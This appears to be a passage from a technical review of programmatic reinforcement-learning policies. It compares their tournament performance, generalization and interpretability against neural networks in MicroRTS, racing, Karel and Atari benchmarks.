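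Choosing targets is a bandit problem, in which each option has an unknown reward and the system has to divide its attempts between trying new options and repeating good ones. There are too many combinations of features to try them all, so the method first assumes that each feature contributes separately to winning, and uses this assumption to propose promising combinations. A human still has to choose the features, which Aleixo and Lelis acknowledge as a limitation. They suggest that a system could derive the features from a formal description of the game.

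### Tournaments against other programs

Moraes and colleagues tested 2L in a simulated competition on seven maps. They ran each learning method eight times and held a tournament among the eight resulting programs to choose the best one to enter. The opponents included COAC, two simple scripts, and Mayari, another hand-written script that had won a competition. Win rates count a draw as half a win.

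| Method | Against COAC | Against Mayari | Against all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2L | 76% | 66% | 72% |
| Double oracle | 70% | 55% | 67% |
| Fictitious play | 63% | 64% | 63% |
| Iterated best response | 48% | 49% | 46% |

All four methods used hill climbing in the same language, so the 26-point overall difference came from the choice of opponents. The gap between 2L and double oracle is less certain, because 2L won 57 percent of their direct matches with a standard deviation of 30 points.

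Aleixo and Lelis ran a larger tournament, with 24 agents on three maps. These are some of the results:

| Agent | 24×24 | 32×32 | 64×64 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilevel search, iterated best response | 85% | 92% | 89% | 89% |
| Bilevel search, fictitious play | 95% | 85% | 85% | 88% |
| Sketch from COAC, iterated best response | 70% | 83% | 87% | 80% |
| COAC | 78% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Mayari | 87% | 70% | 65% | 74% |
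| Simulated annealing alone, iterated best response | 67% | 50% | 75% | 64% |
| A3N | 11% | 10% | 2% | 8% |

These win rates aren't comparable with those for 2L, because this field contained many more weak agents. The bilevel searches also had an advantage because they began with a library of programs from a two-day run on another map, while plain simulated annealing started from nothing. In separate experiments without that library, bilevel search still produced stronger programs than simulated annealing when both used the same self-play method.

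Iterated best response did surprisingly well here. Aleixo and Lelis point to how they picked their entries: they held a tournament among the last 20 programs and entered the winner. Testing against many earlier programs at the end seems to make up for some of what iterated best response misses during training.

### Programs against neural agents

Neither tournament included a neural agent, but that changed after RAISocketAI, a deep reinforcement learning agent, won the official competition. InnateCoder, which builds programs from fragments written by language models, uses 2L to choose its training opponents. Moraes and colleagues played nine of its programs, chosen at random from 30 runs, against each of three past winners on four maps.

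| Language model that wrote the fragments | Against COAC | Against Mayari | Against RAISocketAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 71% | 36% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 44% | 58% | 70% | 57% |
| Both | 70% | 46% | 73% | 63% |

The result against the neural agent thus ranges from a clear loss to a clear win, depending on where the fragments came from. This doesn't show that Llama writes better fragments than GPT-4o for beating networks, because the two versions learned roughly equally well when they played programs in the same language. All three winners use strategies that the language can't express, so self-play never trains against closely similar opponents. With only nine programs, chance could also affect the results. The combined version's 63 percent average is encouraging but doesn't establish a reliable lead.

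RAISocketAI also had a larger training budget. To compare on equal terms, Moraes and colleagues trained 15 PPO networks by self-play on a 16×16 map and ran InnateCoder 15 times, with 300 million game steps per run. InnateCoder won more than 70 percent of the matches, and no network did better than five wins and five losses. The networks needed about three days with a graphics card, while InnateCoder took less than 36 hours on a single processor. The networks had the advantage of each training for only one of the two starting positions, while InnateCoder's programs had to play from both.

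However, PPO had to learn to control units from scratch, while the commands in InnateCoder's language already handle much of that control. Ready-made commands may help less when detailed control decides the match, as on the small map where Moraes and Lelis's programs lost to a neural agent more often than they won.

Researchers organized all of these tournaments themselves. The official MicroRTS AI competition continued in 2025 with a main track for established techniques and an informal one for newer methods that need more time or special equipment. In 2026 a separate MicroRTS LLM Competition tested language models on 8×8 and 16×16 maps against six fixed opponents, including COAC, a script from 2020.

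An entrant in the official competition has to play on a set of maps. Aleixo and Lelis synthesized a separate program for each map, and even each starting position. InnateCoder also searched for a new program on every map, with a description of that map in the language model's instructions.

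## Do programs generalize better than neural networks?

Experiments that search for a new program on every map don't show whether one program would work on several. Many papers on programmatic policies claim that programs handle new situations better than neural networks. To test this, researchers train a policy in one setting, such as a race track, and then run it in another without further training. They call the second setting out-of-distribution (OOD) because it is unlike anything in training.

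### Unfamiliar tracks and blocked sensors

Verma and colleagues supported the claim with neurally directed program search (NDPS), which finds a program that imitates a trained network. They tested both the network and the program on two new tracks about as difficult as the training track.

| Trained on | Tested on | Neural network | NDPS program, lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG track 2 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
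| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

The programs finished all four tracks, while the networks finished none. On average, the networks completed nearly all of a 3,274-metre lap of Ruudskogen but less than half a lap of Alpine 2.

In another test, Verma and colleagues made the engine speed and track position sensors fail at random during the race, returning empty readings. The table shows how far each policy drove before crashing.

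| Chance of blocking | Network, CG-Speedway-1 | Program, CG-Speedway-1 | Network, Aalborg | Program, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| 90% | 17 m | 200 m | 20 m | 287 m |

Verma and colleagues picked these two sensors because the programs depend on them. The network still had 27 working sensors but crashed almost immediately. However, it was never trained on missing readings, and the outcome may depend on what number replaces a missing reading. Training a network with randomly failing sensors would show whether a program is needed for this kind of robustness.

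Verma and colleagues suggest that a well-designed sketch acts as a regularizer, a restriction that keeps a policy from fitting its training data too closely. On this view, programs generalize because the language rules out the erratic policies that a network can learn.

### Mixed results for PROPEL

In 2019 Verma and colleagues ran a larger test of PROPEL, which alternates between training a network and finding a program that imitates it. They trained policies on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four. Each cell gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 seeds, first for PROPEL's PID programs and then for networks trained with DDPG. "Crash" means that the car crashed for more than half the seeds.

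| Trained on | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | – | 124 / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| E-Road | 102 / 92 | – | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| Aalborg | 201 / 91 | 228 / crash | – | 217 / crash | crash / crash |
| Ruudskogen | 131 / crash | 135 / crash | crash / crash | – | crash / crash |
| Alpine 2 | 222 / crash | 231 / crash | 184 / crash | crash / crash | – |

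PROPEL has a median lap time in 10 of the 20 combinations, and DDPG has one in only two. DDPG's network was faster in both, and took less than half as long in one. In the other ten combinations, both kinds of policy usually crashed. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that PROPEL's generalization leaves much room for improvement.

These counts also exaggerate the programs' advantage. Of the networks trained on Ruudskogen and Alpine 2, 68 and 92 percent respectively had crashed on their training track, so the last two rows mostly reflect failed training. Those rows contain five of the eight combinations in which only PROPEL has a lap time. PROPEL also started from a slow hand-written controller that never crashed on any of the five tracks. If every run began with that controller, training made the programs faster but worse on other tracks.

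### Larger Karel grids

Trivedi and colleagues made a similar case for LEAPS, which searches a learned space of Karel programs. They trained policies on 8×8 or 12×12 grids and tested them on 100×100 grids. Each table entry below gives the average return on the small grid, then on the large one.

| Task | LEAPS program | Network that sees the whole grid | Recurrent network with Karel's perceptions |
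|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 |

Even in these results, programs didn't always generalize. LEAPS's programs transferred perfectly on StairClimber and Maze, where both networks failed, but they lost about three quarters of their score on TopOff and all of it on Harvester. The recurrent network, meanwhile, kept its score on FourCorners.

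### Racing with a more cautious reward

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues challenged all three lines of evidence in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. They suspected that the racing programs transferred because they drove more slowly. To test this, they trained new networks with a reward that includes an extra factor $\beta$:

$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d| = V\left(\beta\cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|\right).$$

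$V$ is speed, $\theta$ the angle to the track and $d$ the distance from the centre line. The original reward has $\beta = 1$, and the cautious version has $\beta = 0.5$. Driving faster raises the reward only while the expression in brackets is positive, which happens less often when $\beta$ is smaller. For a car on the centre line, the expression reaches zero at an angle of 45 degrees under the original reward and at about 27 degrees under the cautious one. If the car is 10 degrees off course and $d$ is 0.3, the expression is 0.51 under the original reward but only 0.02 under the cautious one, where accelerating therefore gains almost nothing.

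The table compares the new networks with the original results. The last column counts only networks that had learned to complete their training track.

| Track | NDPS | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| CG track 2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
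| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Neural networks can evidently generalize on this benchmark. Of the successful networks trained on CG-Speedway-1, 76 percent transferred to CG track 2 and 69 percent to E-Road. All the successful networks trained on Aalborg transferred to both new tracks.

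Leaving out the networks that never learned their training track makes sense if the question is whether a working policy transfers. The three original networks had also learned their tracks, and all crashed on the new ones. But the failed runs matter to someone choosing a training method. When they are included, only about a third of the runs on CG-Speedway-1 and 27 percent of those on Aalborg produced a network that could drive a given new track. Leaving them out may also favour networks that drive carefully, if those were the most likely to finish a lap.

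Rajabpour and colleagues took the results for the original reward from the 2018 paper, so the two sets of networks may differ in more than their reward. The new training runs, for example, include a small penalty on large weights. Training networks with $\beta = 1$ in the same code would isolate the effect of the reward.

It is also hard to tell whether programs keep some advantage. On CG-Speedway-1, the cautious networks drove 16 seconds a lap slower than the program, but some crashed on the new tracks, while all three programs finished. If each program had only a 10 in 13 chance of finishing, though, all three would still finish 46 percent of the time. On Aalborg, the cautious networks were 14 seconds faster than the program and all transferred, but there were only four.

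### Karel with fewer inputs

Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network for Karel the same perceptions as the programs, plus its last action as a very simple memory. In StairClimber, a robot can have the same perceptions going up the stairs as coming down, but its last action helps the network tell the two cases apart.

This network scored 1.00 on both small and large grids for StairClimber, Maze, TopOff and FourCorners. On Harvester, its score fell from 0.59 on the small grid to 0.04 on the large one, while that of LEAPS fell from 0.45 to 0.00. The network therefore matched or beat LEAPS on all five tasks. The limit of 10,000 steps per test episode can't fully explain its low Harvester score. Picking up a marker from every cell takes about 20,000 actions, so a score of about 0.5 was still possible.

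The network's inputs explain much of this success. Karel's perceptions distinguish 16 situations and there are five possible last actions, so the network receives at most 80 different inputs after the first step. None of these inputs depends directly on the size of the grid, so a larger grid adds few if any new ones, although the network may have to repeat its behaviour many more times. For a network that takes the whole grid as input, a larger grid is an entirely new input.

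The recurrent network in the earlier experiment had the same perceptions and still did poorly, so reducing the inputs alone isn't enough. Rajabpour and colleagues think the simpler network is also easier to train. Finding good training settings still took some effort. They tried different learning rates, network sizes and other settings, which give 216 combinations. They report that four combinations besides the one they chose generalized perfectly on four of the five tasks.

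LEAPS is also not the strongest program search. Carvalho and colleagues showed that simple hill climbing scores 1.00 on all five training tasks, including Harvester, where the small network reached only 0.59. A better comparison would also test those programs on the large grids, where some might fail. Their program for Seeder, for example, contains `repeat 10: move`, which always takes the robot to a wall on an 8×8 grid but covers only a tenth of a row on a 100×100 grid.

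### Parking

Both kinds of policy did badly at leaving a tight parking space when Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the experiment. They trained 30 state machines using Inala and colleagues' method, and 15 networks using deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action. They tested each policy from 100 starting positions with the parked cars as far apart as in training, and from 100 with the cars closer together.

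| Measure | State machines, training | State machines, test | Networks, training | Networks, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that solved all 100 positions | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Average share of positions solved | 26% | 16% | 86% | 18% |

The first measure favours state machines, and the second slightly favours networks. Which measure matters depends on how someone plans to use the policies. If they can train many and keep one that performs perfectly in training, state machines look better, because both state machines that did so also solved every test position. If they have to use the first policy they train, state machines and networks are about equally good.

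Generalization can also be measured by how much performance drops between training and test. The drop is 10 percentage points for state machines and 68 for networks. But this measure favours policies that do badly in training, because their performance has less room to fall.

The perfect policies provide some evidence that programs generalize better, though it is limited. Eight policies were perfect in training, and only the two state machines among them stayed perfect in the test. If the kind of policy made no difference, there would be a 1 in 28 chance that the two policies that stayed perfect were the state machines. However, this pattern rests on only two policies, and the state machines had a teacher that used a model of how the car moves.

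The low success rate also affects how to interpret the original result, which came from the best of five state machines. If only 2 in 30 are perfect, five attempts produce at least one perfect machine about 29 percent of the time.

### What explains the difference?

Programs could generalize better for at least four reasons. Their form might make general solutions more likely, or they might use fewer inputs. They might drive more slowly, or a weak search might leave them less specialized to the training task.

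PROPEL's PID programs are all written in the same language, so its results are useful for examining speed. The table below combines the programs' median lap times on the training tracks with the track lengths.

| Trained on | Average speed there | Other tracks with a median lap time, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 122 km/h | 1 |
| E-Road | 98 km/h | 1 |
| Ruudskogen | 95 km/h | 2 |
| Aalborg | 63 km/h | 3 |
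| Alpine 2 | 53 km/h | 3 |

The slower programs handled more tracks, and the hand-written controller, which averaged only 34 to 38 km/h, never crashed. But speed alone may not explain this pattern, because programs trained on slow, twisting tracks also get more practice with sharp bends and then face easier tests. Speed is even less likely to explain the blocked-sensor results, since the network on CG-Speedway-1 crashed within 21 metres of the start.

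In racing, slow driving is hard to separate from weak optimization because the reward depends on speed. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL would stop generalizing if they found programs with higher returns on their training tracks. But higher training returns don't always prevent generalization. In Karel, the small network got higher training scores than LEAPS on TopOff and FourCorners, and kept them on the large grids.

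Having fewer inputs seems to matter in Karel, but the cautious racing networks transferred with all 29 sensors, so reducing the inputs was not necessary there. It might still help, because a policy can't learn a misleading connection with a sensor it doesn't receive. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects generalization across scales to small abstract state spaces. It also points out that even with unlimited data and computation, an agent learns only to solve its training task, and no learning algorithm can overcome too large a difference between the training and test tasks.

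These experiments would help separate the four explanations:

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the policy | Give programs and networks the same inputs, memory and reward, and compare those with similar training returns | Programs still transfer more often |
| Fewer inputs | Train the racing network only on recent readings of track position and engine speed | The network finishes new tracks without driving more slowly |
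| Slower driving | Limit a trained network's speed on new tracks, and raise a program's engine-speed targets | The network stops crashing and the program starts |
| Weaker optimization | Save policies throughout training and test each one on new tasks | Transfer gets worse as the training return rises, for programs and networks alike |

The first experiment needs the most care, because a program's advantage over an ordinary network could come from its PID controllers rather than from being a program. Verma and colleagues found that PROPEL's decision trees, which are also programs, generalized better than DDPG but worse than the PID programs. It would therefore be useful to add a third policy to the comparison, a network combined with a fixed controller, like the ones Verma tested in racing.

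### A maze that needs memory

Rajabpour and colleagues leave open the possibility that programs have an advantage, but argue that the usual benchmarks are poorly suited to finding one. They propose SparseMaze, a task that should favour programs that can use data structures such as stacks and queues. In an ordinary Karel maze, a robot can reach the goal by following the wall on its right, which requires almost no memory. SparseMaze has wider corridors, so the robot can lose contact with the walls and may need to remember where it has been.

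They searched for a program with FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes new versions of a function and the search keeps those that score well. After 21 iterations it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. The algorithm starts at the robot's position and visits every cell one step away, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. In this small example the start is at the top left and `#` is a wall:

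```
0 1 2
1 # 3
2 3 4
```

Each number is the length of the shortest path to that cell. The algorithm keeps a queue of cells to examine next and a list of cells it has already seen so that it doesn't add them again. Neither depends on the size of the maze, so the same code works on any grid.

The program scored 1.00 on both the 20×20 training mazes and the 100×100 test mazes. A recurrent network trained with PPO scored 0.09 and 0.11, averaged over 30 seeds. The network barely learned the training task, so its low test score doesn't show a failure to generalize. It received no reward until it reached the goal, so it may have failed because it rarely got there and had little to learn from, rather than because it couldn't remember its route.

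The comparison is also unfair because the program result comes from a single run, and because the language model had been trained on large amounts of code, which almost certainly included breadth-first search. FunSearch may therefore have recalled a textbook algorithm instead of discovering one. The result does not show that a search could build the algorithm from basic operations.

The program could also read the complete map of walls and the exact position of the goal, and the prompt explained how, although Rajabpour and colleagues describe the agent as sensing only the cells around it. They acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between states. The search may examine a cell on one side of the maze and then one on the other, which is easy on a map but not for a robot that has to walk. Their Karel experiment shows how much inputs can matter, so a fair version of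 SparseMaze should either also give the network the map or restrict the program to local perceptions. It should also repeat the program search several times.

The task as tested doesn't require shortest paths. A policy earns the full reward of 1 for reaching the goal by any route, so even inefficient exploration could succeed. Scoring route length would test more directly whether a policy can plan.

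### Can the policy exist, and can training find it?

Rajabpour and colleagues revised the work as *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2026) for the machine learning conference ICML. The new version makes a stronger claim, that neural policies can generalize as well as programs or better on the original benchmarks. The 2025 parking results fit this claim only if judged by average success rate, since no network solved every test position.

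The revised paper proposes that generalization requires expressivity, meaning that the set of possible policies includes one that generalizes, and discoverability, meaning that the search can find it. Rajabpour and colleagues argue that both programs and networks could express a general solution on these benchmarks, but that the networks needed different training to find it. They needed a more cautious reward in racing, and fewer inputs in Karel, with the last action included as one of them.

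Rajabpour and colleagues still propose SparseMaze as a benchmark on their project page. SparseMaze shows why expressivity depends on the particular language, not just on whether the policy is a program. FunSearch wrote ordinary Python, which has queues and variables. LEAPS and hill climbing searched for programs in the Karel language, which has neither, so they couldn't find breadth-first search however long they ran.

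## How much of a programmatic policy can a person understand?

The breadth-first search that FunSearch wrote for the maze is easy to understand, partly because programmers already know it from textbooks. Most policies found by search are new, so people have to work them out from the code. They may want to know which action the program takes in one state, how it behaves over an episode, or why that behaviour works. Code can make single actions obvious without making it clear why the policy succeeds.

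### Three questions about one line of code

The CartPole program that Hu and colleagues printed pushes the cart left if

$$-0.16 - 0.31f_0 - 2.1f_1 - 6.6f_2 - 2.3f_3 > 0$$

and right otherwise. Here $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the cart's position and velocity, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity, and right is positive. Working out the action takes a few seconds:

| State | Sum | Action |
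|---|---|---|
| Cart at rest in the centre, pole leaning right by 0.05 but swinging back left at 0.3 | −0.16 − 0.33 + 0.69 = 0.20 | Left |
| Cart in the centre and moving left at 0.5, pole upright and still | −0.16 + 1.05 = 0.89 | Left |

In the first row, pushing left slows the pole's return so that it doesn't swing too far past upright. In the second row, the cart is already drifting left and the program pushes it further left, which tips the pole to the right. The program then has to push right to catch the pole, and this also stops the drift. Someone who didn't know the mechanics might think the left push was a mistake and reverse the sign of the velocity weight, and the cart would probably run off the track.

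The formula also suggests how the cart will move over a whole episode. If the cart is at rest under an upright pole, the sum is zero only when $f_0 = -0.16/0.31$, or about −0.52. The cart should therefore drift towards a point half a unit left of the centre. This explains why the program pushes right when everything is still at the centre. The push tips the pole left, and the cart then follows it. To work this out, a reader needs some knowledge of how carts and poles move, as well as the code.

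The sizes of the weights are easy to misread because the readings have different units. The weight on the angle is 21 times the weight on the position. An episode ends if the pole leans by more than about 0.21 radians or the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre. Within those limits, the angle can contribute up to 1.39 to the sum and the position up to 0.74, so the angle's largest contribution is less than twice the position's.

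This program is also shorter than the method's usual output. The three CartPole programs in Hu and colleagues' main comparison had an average depth of 4.67, so the printed program either came from another run or had redundant conditions removed.

### Thirty readings and five conditions

The same language allows a program with 30 sensor readings and a chain of five conditions, each a weighted sum of all the readings.

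| | CartPole program | 30 readings, five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the conditions | 5 | 155 |
| Multiplications to find one action | 4 | 30 to 150 |
| Branches that end in an action | 2 | 6 |

If a program had several conditions, a patient reader could still compute any single action, but general patterns would be much harder to see. In the CartPole program, increasing the pole's angle can only switch the action from left to right, but with several conditions, increasing one reading might switch the action to right and then back to left. Each condition also applies only in states where all the earlier ones failed, so a reader can't interpret it on its own.

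Programs like this are called oblique decision trees because their conditions combine several readings. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis accept in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) that small oblique trees with few inputs are probably interpretable, but doubt that deep trees with many inputs are. Having many sensors available doesn't necessarily make a program hard to understand, since it may use only a few of them. The acceleration rule in Verma and colleagues' racing program used only two of the 29 available sensors.

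### Who chose the inputs?

Much of a program's clarity comes from inputs that someone designed. Suppose a paddle in a video game has to move up whenever the ball is above it, and each can be at one of eight heights. A decision tree that compares one coordinate at a time with a fixed number needs at least 14 tests to get this right in every case. If a designer adds the ball's height minus the paddle's height as an input, one test is enough.

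*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that turns a neural policy into a tree program that tests combinations of meaningful features. It reports that people can explain and edit the resulting programs.

But a designed input can also hide complexity. The scheduling programs described earlier contain a number called ST, which measures how uneven the remaining operation times are. A reader can see that a high ST changes the rule, but needs the definition of ST and the data behind it to find out which jobs made it high. By choosing the inputs, the designer has also decided which differences between situations the program can detect.

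### A readable program for Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, which play Atari games. People can inspect each stage of an agent's processing.

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and colours.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds.
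3. PPO trains a small neural network to choose actions from these relations.
4. VIPER, the imitation method described earlier, turns that network into a decision tree.

In Skiing, for example, one path through the tree goes right because the horizontal distance between the player and the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

In Pong, where each player moves a paddle to return a ball, the tree mostly ignored the ball and compared the heights of the two paddles. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so their heights have a correlation above 99 percent. When they made the opponent invisible, the agent's score fell to the level of random play. The tree showed what the agent relied on, but the researchers had to study the game to learn why this worked.

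Ordinary deep networks trained on Pong failed the same test. Their importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that seem to affect a network's decision, had looked sensible because they marked both paddles and the ball. The tree was more useful as a warning because it showed which comparison determined the action.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent. They also changed the rewards in some games. In Kangaroo, the aim is to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but the agent stayed on the bottom floor and punched monkeys because this earned more points. When they added a reward for getting closer to the baby, the agent completed the level. The table shows average game scores with and without such guidance.

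| Game | SCoBots without guidance | SCoBots with guidance | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |

The guided agents did much worse in Boxing, probably because the researchers had removed useful relations. People can easily edit this kind of policy, but they can also be wrong about which relations to keep.

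SCoBots' trees depend on the designed relations more than the networks do. Without the relations, the trees did worse on six of nine games, while the neural versions did significantly worse on only one. A network can compute a missing distance internally, but these trees can't. Delfosse and colleagues also acknowledge that their relations don't describe the layout of a maze, which matters in games such as Ms. Pac-Man.

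### When a network supplies the objects

These experiments avoided most of the difficulty of vision because the object extractor read nearly perfect information from the game's memory. In one test, Delfosse and colleagues added small position errors and a 5 percent chance of missing an object. Only the Kangaroo agents got noticeably worse, but the agents in this test chose actions with neural networks rather than trees.

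Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the memory reader with a neural network that finds objects in the image. A clustering step then labeled each object by its appearance. For the last stage, they turned the action network into a set of if-then rules instead of a tree.

In Skiing, the detector often labelled trees on the slope as the player. Suppose the player is 5 pixels from the flag, but the detector mistakes a tree 20 pixels from the flag for the player. The rule "go right if the distance is more than 15" then fires. A reader who checks the rule will find nothing wrong with it, because the error is in its input. The only way to find the error is to compare the list of objects with the picture.

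A missed object causes a similar problem. The system fills in zeros for it, so the rules receive the same input for missing information as for a real reading of zero.

Grandien and colleagues measured how detection errors affected scores in Pong and Boxing, but they didn't train an agent on Skiing. For each game, the table uses the setup that worked best with detected objects and rules. The highest possible score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

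| How the agent chooses actions | Source of objects | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Game memory | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules | Game memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Neural network | Detector | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules | Detector | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Boxing, switching from a network to rules lowered the score by less than 2 points, while switching to detected objects lowered it by 28. Making both changes lowered it by 41, more than the two drops combined. In Pong, the detector often missed the ball, but its errors lowered the score less than the switch to rules did. These scores are averages over only five episodes, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

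The rules were also hard to read. Grandien and colleagues say there are too many of them, their conditions are long, and several rules recommending different actions can apply at once. The agent then takes a majority vote. Each rule is simple enough to follow, but to predict the agent's action, a reader has to find all the rules that apply and count their votes.

### Can another reader rebuild the program?

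Bashir and colleagues tried to measure readability using language models as readers. Their score, called LINT, works as follows:

1. One copy of GPT-4 gets a program and a description of its language, and explains the program in ordinary words. It may mention numbers but mustn't go line by line or use programming jargon.
2. Another copy checks the explanation for jargon, and the system asks for a new explanation if it finds any.
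3. A third copy gets the explanation and the description of the language, and tries to write the program again.
4. The system repeats step 3 five times and keeps the version that behaves most like the original.

They tested LINT on clear and deliberately confusing programs for ten standard tasks, such as sorting. The third copy rebuilt every clear program correctly and none of the confusing ones. The confusing programs had won an international contest for obscure code, so the difference in readability was extreme.

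A more relevant test used programs for the strategy game MicroRTS. Bashir and colleagues added lines of code that did not change what the programs did. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original, and how often it got the same result against ten opponents.

| Program | Same action | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| With 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 |
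| With 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 |
| Written by people | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| With 38 useless lines | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| With 71 useless lines | 0.85 | 0.80 |

For comparison, a different program picked at random from the 20 searched programs scored 0.733 and 0.615. With 23 useless lines, the explanation was therefore no better than a random choice as a guide to the original. This matters for program search because a simple hill climb has no step that removes useless code, as the Seeder program for Karel showed. The programs written by people held up better, but they were in Java, which GPT-4 presumably handled far better than the small language of the searched programs.

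LINT measures whether someone can describe a program well enough for it to be rebuilt, which doesn't require understanding why it works. In one example, the original program prioritized the training of workers over all other spending. The explanation left out this priority, and the rebuilt program put the training command in a different place. The two programs still behaved identically, because the player can't afford or produce anything else early in the game.

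Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may know more about the game than the intended reader, or less about the programming language. They still regard studies with people as the gold standard.

### Run time and file size

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measured readability without human readers. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks, including weighted sums, decision trees, oblique trees and very small networks. They then rewrote policies of each kind as plain Python, with every calculation spelled out and no array operations. They used the time needed to compute an action as a proxy for how hard it is for a person to work out one decision, and file size as a proxy for how hard it is to read the whole policy.

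The two measures can rank policies differently. Trees run quickly because each decision follows only one path, but a small network can take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The kind of policy with the best balance of readability and performance also varied by task. It was a small network in LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land softly, and a tree in Pong.

The number of inputs was the best predictor of both measures. Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. These policies all learned by imitation, so a readable policy for Seaquest may still exist.

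Both measures ignore meaning. Renaming `pole_angle` to `f2` makes a file smaller but harder to read. Kohler and colleagues also print a policy for MountainCar that has nine numbers. It computes one score for each action from the car's position $p$ and velocity $v$, and takes the action with the highest score:

$$\text{left} = 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575$$
$$\text{coast} = -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63$$
$$\text{right} = -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054$$

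Near the bottom of the valley, where $p = -0.5$, a car moving left at 0.02 gets scores of 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. If the car is moving right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. At this position, the policy mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. This summary is more useful than the nine numbers, but a reader can't tell from file size or run time that such a summary exists.

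Spelling out every step also penalizes loops, because a short instruction to repeat a movement ten times becomes ten instructions. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more work for loops whose length depends on the state, since the program's measured size would then change during an episode.

### Evidence from people

There is little direct evidence about how well people understand programmatic policies. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies from 2010 and 2011 in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. The models in those studies made predictions from data and did not control anything over time, as a policy does. In 2023, Bashir and colleagues wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated the interpretability of programmatic policies. In 2026, Hu and colleagues left human evaluation to future work.

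The editing experiment by Trivedi and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. People with no special training improved faulty Karel programs in a few edits, so they must have understood something about the code. But the experiment did not compare programs with other kinds of policy, and the Karel language has only five simple perceptions.

A more informative study would ask people to predict a program's next action, then the outcome of an episode, and then the effect of a change such as hiding the opponent in Pong. Their answers would show whether they understood the policy or just found the code familiar. Hu and colleagues warn that readable syntax can lead people to trust a policy that nobody has properly tested. The study could measure this by also asking people how confident they are in each prediction.

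### Does the program explain the network?

A program that imitates a network replaces it, but reading the program doesn't show how the network works. The search checks only whether the program and the network choose similar actions in the recorded situations, and very different calculations can produce the same actions.

Verma and colleagues' racing programs would be misleading as explanations of the neural networks that guided the search for them. On the four unfamiliar tracks, only the programs finished, so someone who used a program to predict how its network would drive would have been wrong every time. If the program is the policy that drives the car, this mismatch with the network doesn't make it less useful, and a reader can study it directly.

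The exact translation by Orfanos and Lelis is an exception. Each condition in their program corresponds to a neuron switching on or off, so the program does show how the network computes.

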